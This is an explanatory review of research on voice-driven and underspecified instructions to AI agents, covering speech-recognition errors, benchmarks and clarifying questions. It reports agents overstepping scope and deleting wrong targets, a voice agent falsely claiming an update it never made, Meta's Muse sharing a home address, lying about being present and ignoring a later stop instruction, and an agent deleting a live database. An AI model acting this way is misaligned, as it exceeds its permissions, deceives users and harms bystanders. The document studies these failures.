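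The model then picks a tool and fills in its values. An error in the verb can make it pick the wrong tool, as when "move the call" becomes "remove the call". An error in a name or a time usually puts a wrong value into the right tool.

### Which misheard words change the action

Word error rate in automatic speech recognition (ASR) treats all these errors alike. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) measured how much they differ in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* They took 594 spoken requests from two benchmarks and gave a small language model either the true transcript of each request or the output of one of three recognisers. The model produced the right action for 82.3% of the true transcripts and for 71.9% to 74.9% of the recognisers' transcripts.

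The recognisers got 6.3% to 8.1% of the words wrong. These figures overstate the errors, because the count treats "twenty-two" and "22" as different words.

In a second experiment, the researchers edited the true transcripts of 210 requests. They made seven versions of each request, with a single error of a different kind in each version. In "Set the temperature to 22", for example, they could change "the" to "a" or "22" to "32". The right action was still the one the user had originally asked for.

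| What the edit changed | Loss of correct actions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A negation, such as "not" | 25.7 |
| A number, date or time | 21.9 |
| A name | 17.1 |
| A word that tells the agent which action to take | 12.4 |
| Another value that the tool needs | 9.5 |
| A function word, such as "the" | 2.9 |
| Anything else | 1.4 |

A second small model lost slightly different amounts, but the order was the same.

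The sizes of the losses are harder to believe than their order. Changing a number turned a right action into a wrong one in only 51 of the 210 requests. Nearly every change should have done so, because if a transcript has 32 instead of 22, an agent that reads it correctly will set the wrong temperature. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps many of the edits were close to the original, such as "too" for "two", and the model could still work out the intended number.

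The recognisers' own errors followed a similar pattern. Of the 42 transcripts with an error in a negation, 20 led to a wrong action, compared with 19 of the 201 with an error in a function word. Some transcripts contained several errors, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one error.

An agent can sometimes catch a misheard name by checking the calendar, but the same check won't catch a missing "don't". A call with Sam is on the calendar whether the user said "cancel it" or "don't cancel it".

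### Tests on single requests

Mishearing seems to do less harm with better models. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) used speech software to read aloud 313 requests from Confetti, an existing written benchmark. All the requests needed a tool call. The scores below give partial credit for text values that are close to correct.

| Model | Written request | Spoken request, heard directly | Spoken request, transcribed first |
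|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

These models scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower when the request was spoken instead of written, and neither design was consistently better. The small model in the study by Wang and colleagues lost 7.4 to 10.4 points, depending on the recogniser, but that study's scoring had stricter rules for values.

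This difference could change what an agent should do. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, the chance of misreading an instruction given on the move was 20%, and asking at once became worthwhile above about 27%. If dictation added 5 points, the agent should still act without asking, but if it added 10, asking would be better.

Laskar and colleagues also looked at requests that a model handled correctly in writing but not in speech. Wrong values were the largest group of failures, at 40% to 57% depending on the model. In another 26% to 37%, the model misjudged whether to use a tool at all, which better word recognition may not fix.

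Vagueness lowered scores far more than speech did. When the researchers had language models reword the written requests to make them ambiguous, Qwen3-Omni's score fell by 24.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the switch to speech. A related Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost 14.9. The test exaggerates the harm because only the original tool call counted as correct, so an agent that sensibly asked what the user meant would have scored nothing. Still, the results suggest that a user with ten seconds to spare would do better to add a detail than to pronounce every word carefully.

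### Tests on whole conversations

Agents also get values wrong when the text they receive is accurate. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested only the language model inside a cascade, using 490 simulated phone calls in seven languages and no audio. A language model played the caller, and a program responded to each tool call based on its values, so a wrong tracking number returned an error.

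Six of the seven models were about equally good at picking the right tool, earning 82% to 89% of the available points. They earned only 65% to 78% for putting in the right values, and 42% to 73% for getting the caller the result she asked for. Only 53 of the 490 scenarios contained garbled or split-up words, which Mishra and colleagues say is too few to draw conclusions about recognition errors. Most of the wrong values must therefore have come from the models rather than from anything like mishearing. A model also graded part of each call, and the researchers haven't yet checked its grades against those of human raters.

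*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents as whole systems on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a product or changing a flight. A language model played the customer and spoke with a synthetic voice. An agent succeeded only if the company's records ended up correct and it had told the customer what she needed to know.

The "clean" condition had American accents, no background noise and no interruptions. The "realistic" condition added other accents, street noise, coughs, dropouts and customers who interrupted the agent.

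| Agent | Clean | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% |
| Google | 31% | 26% |

GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in writing, but it could reason at length before each reply, and a caller won't wait for that. GPT-4.1, which replies without reasoning first, completed 54% in writing, only 3 points more than the best voice agent did with clean audio.

The researchers reviewed 91 failed calls to find the first serious mistake in each. On tasks that most agents failed even with clean audio, the agents made 13 of these mistakes in reasoning and 10 in hearing. On tasks that most agents failed only in realistic conditions, they made 16 of each.

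Agents most often got stuck verifying the customer's identity, because they misheard names and email addresses even when the customer spelled them out. A personal agent that is already signed in to its user's accounts avoids that problem, but it still needs names to choose between people. It could also claim to have done something it hasn't, as one agent in the study did when it told a customer, "I've updated your shipping address", without having made any tool call.

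### Newer voice agents

The figures in the *τ-Voice* paper are already out of date. *𝜏-voice*, a blog post by Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model released in August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model released in April 2026. Sierra attributes the latest increase to a model that reasons before it speaks.

More recent models do better still. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark itself, and its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists scores of 79.9% for Phonic 1, 74.5% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 with its Astra model and 71.6% for xAI's Grok Voice 3.0. The GPT-Live-1 score comes from a single trial.

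Scores from the two companies aren't directly comparable. The xAI model that scored 67% on Sierra's leaderboard scored only 52.1% when Artificial Analysis tested it, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Still, the best voice agents have closed most of the gap to the leading text models of early 2026, which Sierra puts at 85%.

Real callers may also be easier to serve than simulated ones, or at least have easier problems. In a separate test by Artificial Analysis (2026), paid participants talk to voice agents, and in August the best agent succeeded in 94.7% of its tasks.

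Apart from that test, the spoken requests in these studies mostly come from speech software rather than from people, who can be distracted. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only recordings of people and labels five kinds of disfluency in them. Its tasks require several linked tool calls, so it comes closer to the case of someone dictating a complicated instruction while thinking about something else.

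### Accents

An average success rate can hide large differences between speakers. On the 114 retail tasks in *τ-Voice*, Ray and colleagues replaced the American accents with a range of others and changed nothing else. The success rate fell from 48% to 30% for the xAI agent and from 71% to 60% for OpenAI's, but only from 45% to 44% for Google's.

These figures measure completed tasks, not misheard words, and the accents were synthetic. Chance probably plays a part too, since the xAI agent did better, at 39%, when noise and interruptions were added to the accents. It is hard to see how those additions could have helped.

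Newer models score much higher overall, but those scores don't show whether the gap between accents has narrowed. If it hasn't, a single threshold for checking with users would work badly for some of them. An agent that often mishears a user should be quicker to check names and times with her than with other people. It could learn when to do this from how often she corrects it.

### Speech meant for someone else

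Sometimes an agent should ignore speech it hears. A user on a train might stop talking to her agent to tell a child, "no, leave it", and the agent should neither reply nor drop the task.

Ray and colleagues tested how agents respond to coughs, murmurs such as "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people such as "hold on". OpenAI's agent correctly ignored only 6% of them, compared with 54% for Google's and 57% for xAI's. Google's agent also failed to answer nearly a third of what customers said to it, so it may have ignored some of these sounds only because it often doesn't respond.

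A good score for conversational manners doesn't prove that an agent can recognise when a remark is meant for somebody else. GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model that ignored only 6% of irrelevant sounds, scores 95.7% for "conversational dynamics" on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. That measure covers pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and murmurs. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains that an agent passes the test for murmurs if it keeps talking through a "yeah" or an "mm-hmm". This is much easier than judging who a whole remark is meant for.

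Some models also tend to act when they shouldn't. In a second benchmark that Laskar and colleagues converted to speech, some requests needed a tool call, while others needed a direct answer or a request for more information. Qwen3-Omni was right in 92.7% of the cases that needed a tool call, but in only 43.9% of those that didn't. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was more balanced, at 85.2% and 73.1%. All these requests were addressed to the model. The same tendency would be more dangerous in a model that also mistook overheard talk for a request.

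The best-known case is from 2018, before language models ran voice assistants. A woman near Portland, Oregon, who gave only her first name, Danielle, learned that her Amazon Echo had recorded a conversation at home and sent it to one of her husband's employees in Seattle. According to DW, the couple had been talking about hardwood floors.

Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation*, an article in Fortune, prints Amazon's statement in full. By Amazon's account, the device made four mistakes in a row:

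1. It woke up because a word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa".
2. It heard a request to send a message, and asked aloud, "To whom?"
3. It heard the name of a contact in the talk that followed, and asked whether that was right.
4. It heard "right".

Amazon called the event "very, very rare" and said it was looking for ways to make it even less likely. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed the sequence, but it is plausible.

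The four mistakes are also less of a coincidence than they look, because they weren't independent. If they had been, and each had a chance of one in a hundred, all four would have happened together only once in a hundred million times. But the same people were talking in the same room throughout, and none of them was talking to the device. After it asked "To whom?", it was presumably trying to match whatever it heard to a name in the contact list. People also say "right" constantly. The spoken confirmation gave little protection, because the device took its answer from the same conversation it had already misheard three times.

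A phone that listens only while the user holds a button would prevent most accidents of this kind. But a user with her hands full is most likely to choose a voice mode that keeps the microphone open, which would not prevent them.

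## What agents do when the instruction leaves something out

An agent can receive every word correctly and still lack something it needs. Agents usually fill the gap themselves and carry on. They ask most often when they see several possible meanings, such as meetings with two Sams, and very rarely when the user has left out a limit such as "this week only". Most of the evidence comes from software work and research questions, so the exact rates don't apply to errands sent from a phone, though the pattern may well hold.

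### From a full instruction to "the old one"

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on 69 tasks in software operations, the work of running and updating software that people already use. The tasks include deleting old files, restarting programs and silencing alarms. The researchers based each one on a public incident, a known security flaw or the documentation of a tool. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, words every task in 32 ways, which makes 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in three respects:

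- **Intent:** how clearly the user states the action, at four levels.
- **Target:** how precisely the user identifies the object, at four levels.
- **Consequences:** whether the action affects something contained, or something shared where a mistake would spread and couldn't be undone.

One task is to delete stale branches, which are separate versions of a project's code that nobody needs any more. In an invented example, the clearest instruction would be "Delete the branch banner-test in the shop project". A vaguer one would be "Delete the stale banner branch", when two branches fit that description, and the vaguest would be "Delete the old one".

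The right action each time is to delete banner-test and nothing else. If the agent deletes banner-login, where a colleague has unfinished work, it has deleted the wrong branch. If it deletes banner-test and every other old branch, it has gone beyond the request. Separately, the intent could be made vaguer by replacing "delete" with "sort out", and a high-stakes version might mention that the whole company relies on the project.

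The files and tools stayed the same whatever the wording. After each run, a program compared the project with its earlier state. Ji and colleagues counted a run as a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. They counted it as an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object, exceeded the scope, or both.

### How often agents overstepped

The researchers tested three models in a harness called OpenCode. They also ran two of the models in their makers' own harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

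| Harness and model | Safe success, share of all runs | Overstep, share of all runs | Overstep, share of runs in which the agent acted | Asked a question, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
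| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract says that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. That range covers only the runs in which the agent acted, as the paper's introduction and definitions show. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

The researchers made most of the prompts vague on purpose, and only two of the 32 wordings of each task state both the action and the target in full. Neither range is therefore an estimate of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

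Vagueness about the target mattered most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of the agents' actions were safe successes. With the vaguest references, only 9% were, and 75% of actions hit a wrong target. Vagueness about intent had a smaller effect, lowering the share of safe successes from 51% to 29%. An agent can often work out what a user wants done with a branch she has named, but if she says "delete the old one", it can't tell which branch she means.

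"The thing with Sam" is a vague target too, though the name makes it less vague than "the old one".

The agents became only slightly more cautious as their guesses got worse. They acted in 71% of runs when the target was exact and in 60% when it was vaguest, although the share of actions that overstepped rose from 32% to 91%. Warnings about the consequences made even less difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the stakes were low and in 64.0% when they were high.

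In the earlier formula for deciding whether to ask, asking becomes more worthwhile as either *p*, the chance of a wrong reading, or *C*, the harm it would do, increases. These agents responded weakly to *p* and hardly at all to *C*. They may have had some excuse for ignoring *C*, because only the wording indicated danger, and the files and tools they could inspect were the same either way.

The type of task also affected how far a mistake spread. When a task changed a single object, such as a ticket in a list of jobs, agents exceeded the scope in 14% to 38% of runs. This rose to 60% for tasks that controlled software releases and traffic, and to 77% for tasks on infrastructure and monitoring. Those tasks go through shared settings, so a change meant for one thing can affect many others. A personal agent can cause a similar problem if it deletes an email from Sam by creating a rule, which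 would also delete Sam's later emails.

### When agents ask

Agents asked for clarification more often as the target got vaguer, but the rate didn't rise steadily as the intent got vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30% of runs when the intent was clearest, 63% at the third level and 50% when it was vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about, because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. When the purpose is vague, the agent has no such list, and a warning about high stakes doesn't identify a missing fact to ask about.

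This is encouraging for the case of the two Sams, where the agent can find both appointments and offer a choice. It is less so for "cancel the thing with Sam" when the call belongs to a weekly series, because the agent has found the right Sam and may not notice that it still has to choose between cancelling one call and cancelling all of them.

Agents almost never refused outright. When they neither acted nor asked, they usually stopped after an analysis, a plan or a trial run that changed nothing. Codex-5.1-mini did this in 26% of its runs in OpenCode. A user who has put her phone away might then assume the task is done.

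Codex-5.1-mini asked questions far more often in the Codex harness (31.8% of runs) than in OpenCode (10.5%), perhaps because Codex gives it a built-in way to ask. Ji and colleagues recommend choosing a harness with such a feature. But the model overstepped just as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and its safe successes were lower, at 15.5% compared with 25.3%. Some of the extra questions may therefore have replaced correct actions rather than wrong ones. *UnderspecBench* gave no replies to questions, so it can't show how many more tasks would have succeeded with an answer.

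A model that asks more questions isn't necessarily better at identifying when one is needed. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), an earlier study of programming tasks, found that models struggled to distinguish complete instructions from incomplete ones.

### What switching off confirmations means

All the agents in UnderspecBench ran with confirmations switched off, so the results show what they do when nobody has to approve their commands. With confirmations on, a user might see "Delete banner-login?" and stop the agent. Ji and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a forecast of accidents in systems where people check what agents do.

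The figures are more relevant to someone who has told an agent to go ahead without asking, or who approves its requests without reading them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, though many of those approvals were presumably correct.

Everyday agents may also have more context than the agents in the study. The test environments left out much of what a colleague would know about a project, whereas a personal agent can search old messages to find out which "thing" the user means. The models in the study are small or out of date by now, and newer ones may use such context better.

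### Missing goals, context and limits

*AM-Bench* tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and distinguished missing details from vague ones. Its 48 tasks include setting permissions on folders, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones. Five models in each of four harnesses attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

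| What was wrong with the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Vague limits | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row mostly reflects that nobody had told the agents about the limits, so the row above it is more useful. When the limits were stated but unclear, agents kept to them almost half the time. In one scheduling task, for example, the vague version still banned clearly secret material but did not make clear whether the ban covered certain profile tools.

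This suggests that a rough limit is much better than none when a user is in a hurry. "Cancel the thing with Sam, just the one" doesn't specify which call she means, but it gives the agent a reason not to cancel the whole series.

The researchers didn't answer the agents' questions in this test either, but they estimated how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced that run's result with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the answer to one question would supply everything missing from the instruction.

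On that assumption, the share of runs that finished the task within its limits would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the limits were missing. These gains imply that agents asked a question in roughly a third of the runs with a missing goal, but in only about 4% or 5% of those with missing limits.

An agent that knows which file to use but not what to produce can't get far without noticing the problem. When a limit is missing, the task still looks complete, so the agent has no particular reason to be unsure. Telling it to "ask when unsure" would therefore do little to prevent mistakes that come from unstated limits.

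*AM-Bench* and UnderspecBench suggest different reasons why agents ask for missing information. Ji and colleagues think it depends mainly on the model, with the harness making it more or less likely. In *AM-Bench*, how often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models. Agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Most of the variation comes from NullClaw, so the results don't establish that harnesses matter more in general, but they do show that the same model can behave quite differently in two products.

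A model's results on complete instructions were also a poor guide to its results on incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models did best when nothing was missing, but came fourth and fifth out of five when something was. Asking questions doesn't explain this, because the models ranked in the same order after the researchers adjusted for it.

Agents were inconsistent too. The model with the best average on incomplete instructions, a version of DeepSeek, succeeded at least once in three attempts in 39.9% of cases, but all three times in only 11.0%. A user who gets one good result may conclude that her agent understands her shorthand, when the same words could easily have produced a different one.

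### Asking, assuming and not noticing

A user may find a misread research question harder to spot than a deleted file. Deep research agents search the web repeatedly and write a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users give these agents incomplete questions.

For two weeks, three junior researchers used an agent called DR Tulu in their own work and rewrote any question that brought an unsatisfactory answer. The final version contained new information in 176 of the 203 cases. In 45% of those 176 cases, the first version had lacked a limit such as a period, place or population. In 37% it had lacked a precise technical term, and in 33% a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to use. The researchers had every reason to be careful with their questions, so users don't have to be in a hurry to leave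 out details. However, three users is a very small sample.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. They sorted the responses to the incomplete questions by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or answered without showing any awareness that something was missing. The table gives the range across the benchmarks for questions from which they had removed every kind of detail they could.

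| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When only the limits on scope were missing, no agent asked in more than 2% of cases on any benchmark.

DR Tulu's low rate of asking is partly due to its design, which treats each question as a new conversation, so a user can't reply to it. GPT-5.4 ran in the same harness with the same tools and asked much more often. Some answers in the last column may come from agents that noticed the gap but didn't mention it, or that reasonably answered a general question as it was asked.

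With all the details gone, scores for how well the answers met the user's original needs fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. One question was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. In another case, the agent covered the omitted detail anyway, and its score did not fall.

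The citations remained about as accurate as before. A user could therefore check several references, find that they support the text, and still have a report on the wrong question. The agents' searches drew less on the user's words and more on terms the models supplied, which may be how the reports drifted from the question.

In three of the four comparisons, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. This doesn't show that stating the assumption caused the loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, and those questions would be harder to answer well in any case.

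The finding is also little evidence for or against the main argument for stating assumptions, which is that the user can correct them, because nobody was there to correct these. But it does suggest that an agent shouldn't expect its guess to be good just because it has told the user about it.

### The keyboard sale

Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, reports that Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, tried out Meta's Muse in late September 2026 by having it handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer was outside his building.

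The fullest account of the incident is Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The buyer, Usman, asked whether the keyboard was still available, and Muse immediately said yes. They agreed on a price, and Muse sent him Robb's address. Several hours later Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about the sale. Usman waited for 20 minutes and left. An hour later he received an apology for being "tied up". He told the Guardian that he thought he had been talking to Robb throughout.

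Robb had given Muse a lot of authority. He had asked it to handle his Marketplace messages and had entered his address as the pickup location. When Muse asked him to choose between "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", he chose "Allow Always". After speaking to David Singleton of Meta, he said this choice had allowed Muse to answer all his Marketplace messages with the information he had provided, including the address. He had expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer. He also said he had never given it permission to share his address with buyers.

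The two sides disagree about what the permission covered. Speaking about other cases, Singleton said that when Meta had investigated similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out at the time that Robb's account and screenshots weren't enough to show whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. According to Techlicious, Meta had promised a notification before anything sensitive happened, but Robb says he never received one about the sale or the visit.

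Muse's explanation supports Robb. It wrote that it had "incorrectly treated" the pickup location and the approval of automatic replies as permission to give buyers the address, and added, "I never asked for consent." This is weak evidence, and Meta's logs would be better, because a language model can produce a plausible confession without a reliable record of why it acted.

Both readings of the permission are reasonable. People usually enter a pickup location so that a buyer will eventually know where to go, and "Allow Always" sounds like permission to reply without checking. But a person selling something for a friend would normally ask when the friend was free before sending anyone over. Robb apparently didn't state that limit because he assumed there would be another approval, and Muse acted as if there were no limit. In this respect the case resembles the *AM-Bench* runs with missing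 limits, except that some of the consequences fell on a family who had never used the agent.

The reply "yep I'm here!" is harder to defend. It was false, and neither the pickup location nor permission to answer messages gave Muse grounds to say it. Better wording on the permission screen, which Robb says Meta promised him, might prevent the first misunderstanding but wouldn't stop an agent from making up its user's location.

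Robb says that he later told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it, and that it gave the address to five of them. If so, this was a different kind of failure, because the new instruction was clear and Muse either lost track of it or failed to apply it to its automatic replies. Meta's own staff later complained of other problems. In Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), employees describe messages from Muse about bank balances that weren't theirs and orders they hadn't placed. These problems are serious, but they are also a different kind of failure, because nobody had given Muse an instruction that it could misread.

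A more destructive case occurred in 2026 at PocketOS, which provides software that car-rental businesses rely on. A coding agent, reportedly working on a task in a test environment, deleted the company's live database and its backups. Ji and colleagues attribute the deletion to an instruction that didn't confine the agent to the test environment, but accounts of the cause differ. Neither this case nor the keyboard sale shows that using a phone or rushing caused the problem.

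## Do clarifying questions help, and can a busy user answer them?

Clarifying questions usually help agents do what users want, at least in tests where a language model plays the user. The gains range from a few percentage points to more than twenty. Real people at a computer also get better results when an assistant asks well-chosen questions. But they often overlook a question inside a long reply, and after answering one they check the result less carefully. None of these experiments tested people who were walking or driving, so the advice below on asking them questions is based mostly on reasoning.

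### What a question can tell the agent

An agent has to decide whether to ask, what to ask and when to ask, and it can get each of these wrong separately. It may notice that "cancel the thing with Sam tomorrow" is unclear but ask something vague, such as "Could you give me more details?" Or it may ask a good question, "Which Sam?", but only after it has emailed one of them.

A common measure of a question's value is its information gain, the amount by which the agent can expect the answer to reduce its uncertainty about what the user means. In simplified form, the definition that Deng and colleagues use is

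*H*(*G*) − average of *H*(*G* | answer)

where *G* is the user's goal and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The average weights each possible answer by its probability. If *n* readings are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ *n*, which is 2 bits for four readings, 1 bit for two and zero for one.

Suppose both of tomorrow's appointments repeat weekly, and the agent assigns equal probability to four readings. The user may want to cancel tomorrow's call with Sam Ortiz, all the calls with him, tomorrow's lunch with Sam Lee, or all the lunches.

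| Question | What the answer leaves | Uncertainty left, on average | Information gain | Chance of then choosing the right reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Four readings | 2 bits | 0 | 25% |
| "Sam Ortiz or Sam Lee?" | Two readings either way | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| "Do you want to end the series of calls with Sam Ortiz?" | One reading after "yes" (probability ¼), three after "no" (¾) | ¾ × log₂ 3 = 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits | 50% |
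| A list of all four readings | One reading | 0 | 2 bits | 100% |

Both short questions double the agent's chance of acting correctly, although "Sam Ortiz or Sam Lee?" has the higher information gain. A "yes" to the question about the series leaves one reading and a "no" leaves three, but averaged over both answers, the agent is as likely to act correctly as it is after asking which Sam.

Asking which Sam the user means is still better, because the mistakes that remain are less harmful. Once the agent knows, it can cancel only tomorrow's appointment, and the user can say later if she wanted to end the series. If the agent asks the other question instead and she answers "no", it might still cancel on the wrong person. Information gain doesn't capture this difference, because it counts all wrong readings equally.

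A question can have high information gain and still have no value. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers tells the agent something about her but doesn't help it choose a flight, whereas asking when she has to arrive may settle the choice.

### Whether to ask

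Models can be bad at deciding when to ask a clarifying question if they haven't been trained to do so. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) gave a small model without this training questions about financial tables and let it either answer or ask for clarification. It asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

They then trained the model with a method called CIGAsk, which has separate rewards for when to ask and how to ask. For the first, they rewarded the model for asking about questions labelled as ambiguous, and penalised it for not asking about those or for asking about clear ones. For the second, they measured how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, according to a fixed copy of the model.

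After training, the model asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. Training used one reward for when to ask and another for how to ask. Without the first, the model asked for clarification on only 17.1% of the ambiguous questions. Without the second, it still did so on 76.3% of them, but its answers afterwards were less accurate.

Only about 16% of the questions in this set are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 (26%) of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of its requests would go to users whose questions were already clear. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, it asked much less often, in 5.6% and 9.4% of cases.

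Huang and colleagues train an agent using measurements of how much a question helps. From the same point in a conversation, they run the task several times with a question and several times without it. They use the difference in results to train a second model to predict how much a question will help, and the agent asks only if the prediction is above zero. In the runs without the question, the agent can still ask one of its own, so the method doesn't credit a question that the agent would have asked anyway.

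One test measured whether an agent asks when instructions are incomplete and goes ahead when they are complete. The trained agent chose correctly 83.95% of the time, compared with 77.47% for the best competing method and 65.74% for the same model without training. But the trained agent recovered only 67.58% of the missing details, weighted by importance.

Their experiments also support the point about the two flights. The agent did worse in all six comparisons when they used information gain, instead of the predicted benefit, to choose which questions to try during training.

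### What to ask

An example from Li and colleagues shows how much the wording of a clarifying question matters. A user asks for the amount of an "operating loss carryforward", and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong figure. The trained model asks which period the user means, the user says the end of 2019, and the model gives the right figure.

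Deng and colleagues trained a small model to ask useful questions of this kind. They couldn't calculate the information gain exactly, because nobody can list every goal a user might have and every answer she might give. But they knew the user's real goal during training, so they rewarded each exchange by how much it raised the probability the model assigned to a written description of that goal. Asking nothing earned a reward of zero, so a question that lowered the probability scored worse than no question.

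They also made the simulated user give details only in reply to a specific question. A more helpful simulated user would have let the model earn its reward by asking vague questions.

When the trained model worked alongside five different agents on customer-service tasks, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. The gain was 5.4 points on 50 airline tasks but only 1.4 points on 115 retail tasks, which is fewer than two extra tasks. The agents were also weak, which limited how much questions could help. One agent completed 15.4% of the tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with questions, and only 18.0% with full instructions from the start, so the questions made up for nearly all the harm done by vagueness.

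Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing details matter most. When they removed different kinds of information from descriptions of real software bugs, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error messages seemed to do the most harm, although the sample was too small to rank the kinds of information with confidence. The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask about the details that mattered. The training also rewarded it for avoiding generic questions and questions that the description already answered or the user couldn't answer.

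CLARITI asks all its questions before the agent starts work. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano on 250 bugs.

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full description | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI beat GPT-5 by only three bugs, so its main advantage is that it needed 41% fewer questions. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may ask better questions without special training.

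Asking more questions eventually stops helping. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while a smaller share of them had answers. Deng and colleagues found that raising the limit on questions helped up to a point, after which success stayed flat or fell. They suspect that the extra exchanges distract the agent.

### Questions that users can't answer

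Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied what makes a question answerable by comparing questions from GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano with the full description of each bug. They counted a question as answerable if the answer was missing from the shortened description but in the full one, and unanswerable if it was in neither. The answerable questions tended to follow four patterns.

| Pattern | Answerable | Unanswerable |
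|---|---|---|
| Ask for something the user can share | "Share the stack trace" (the program's error report) | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Ask for a precise value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Ask for the smallest useful piece | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
| Ask about something the user can do or see | "Run pytest -v and share output" (a command that runs tests) | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

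The differences were statistically significant but small. The same patterns make sense for everyday errands. A user out on the street probably remembers the one detail needed to answer "Is it the three o'clock?", but she would have to work out a policy to answer "How do you usually handle cancellations?"

However, this measure is based on what someone wrote in a bug report rather than on what a user can answer at a given moment. A user at her desk can share an error report in seconds, but on a train she may not have it. She may also know things that are not in the report. A booking reference is a precise value, but a user asked for one might have to search her email with one hand, when the agent could have done the search itself.

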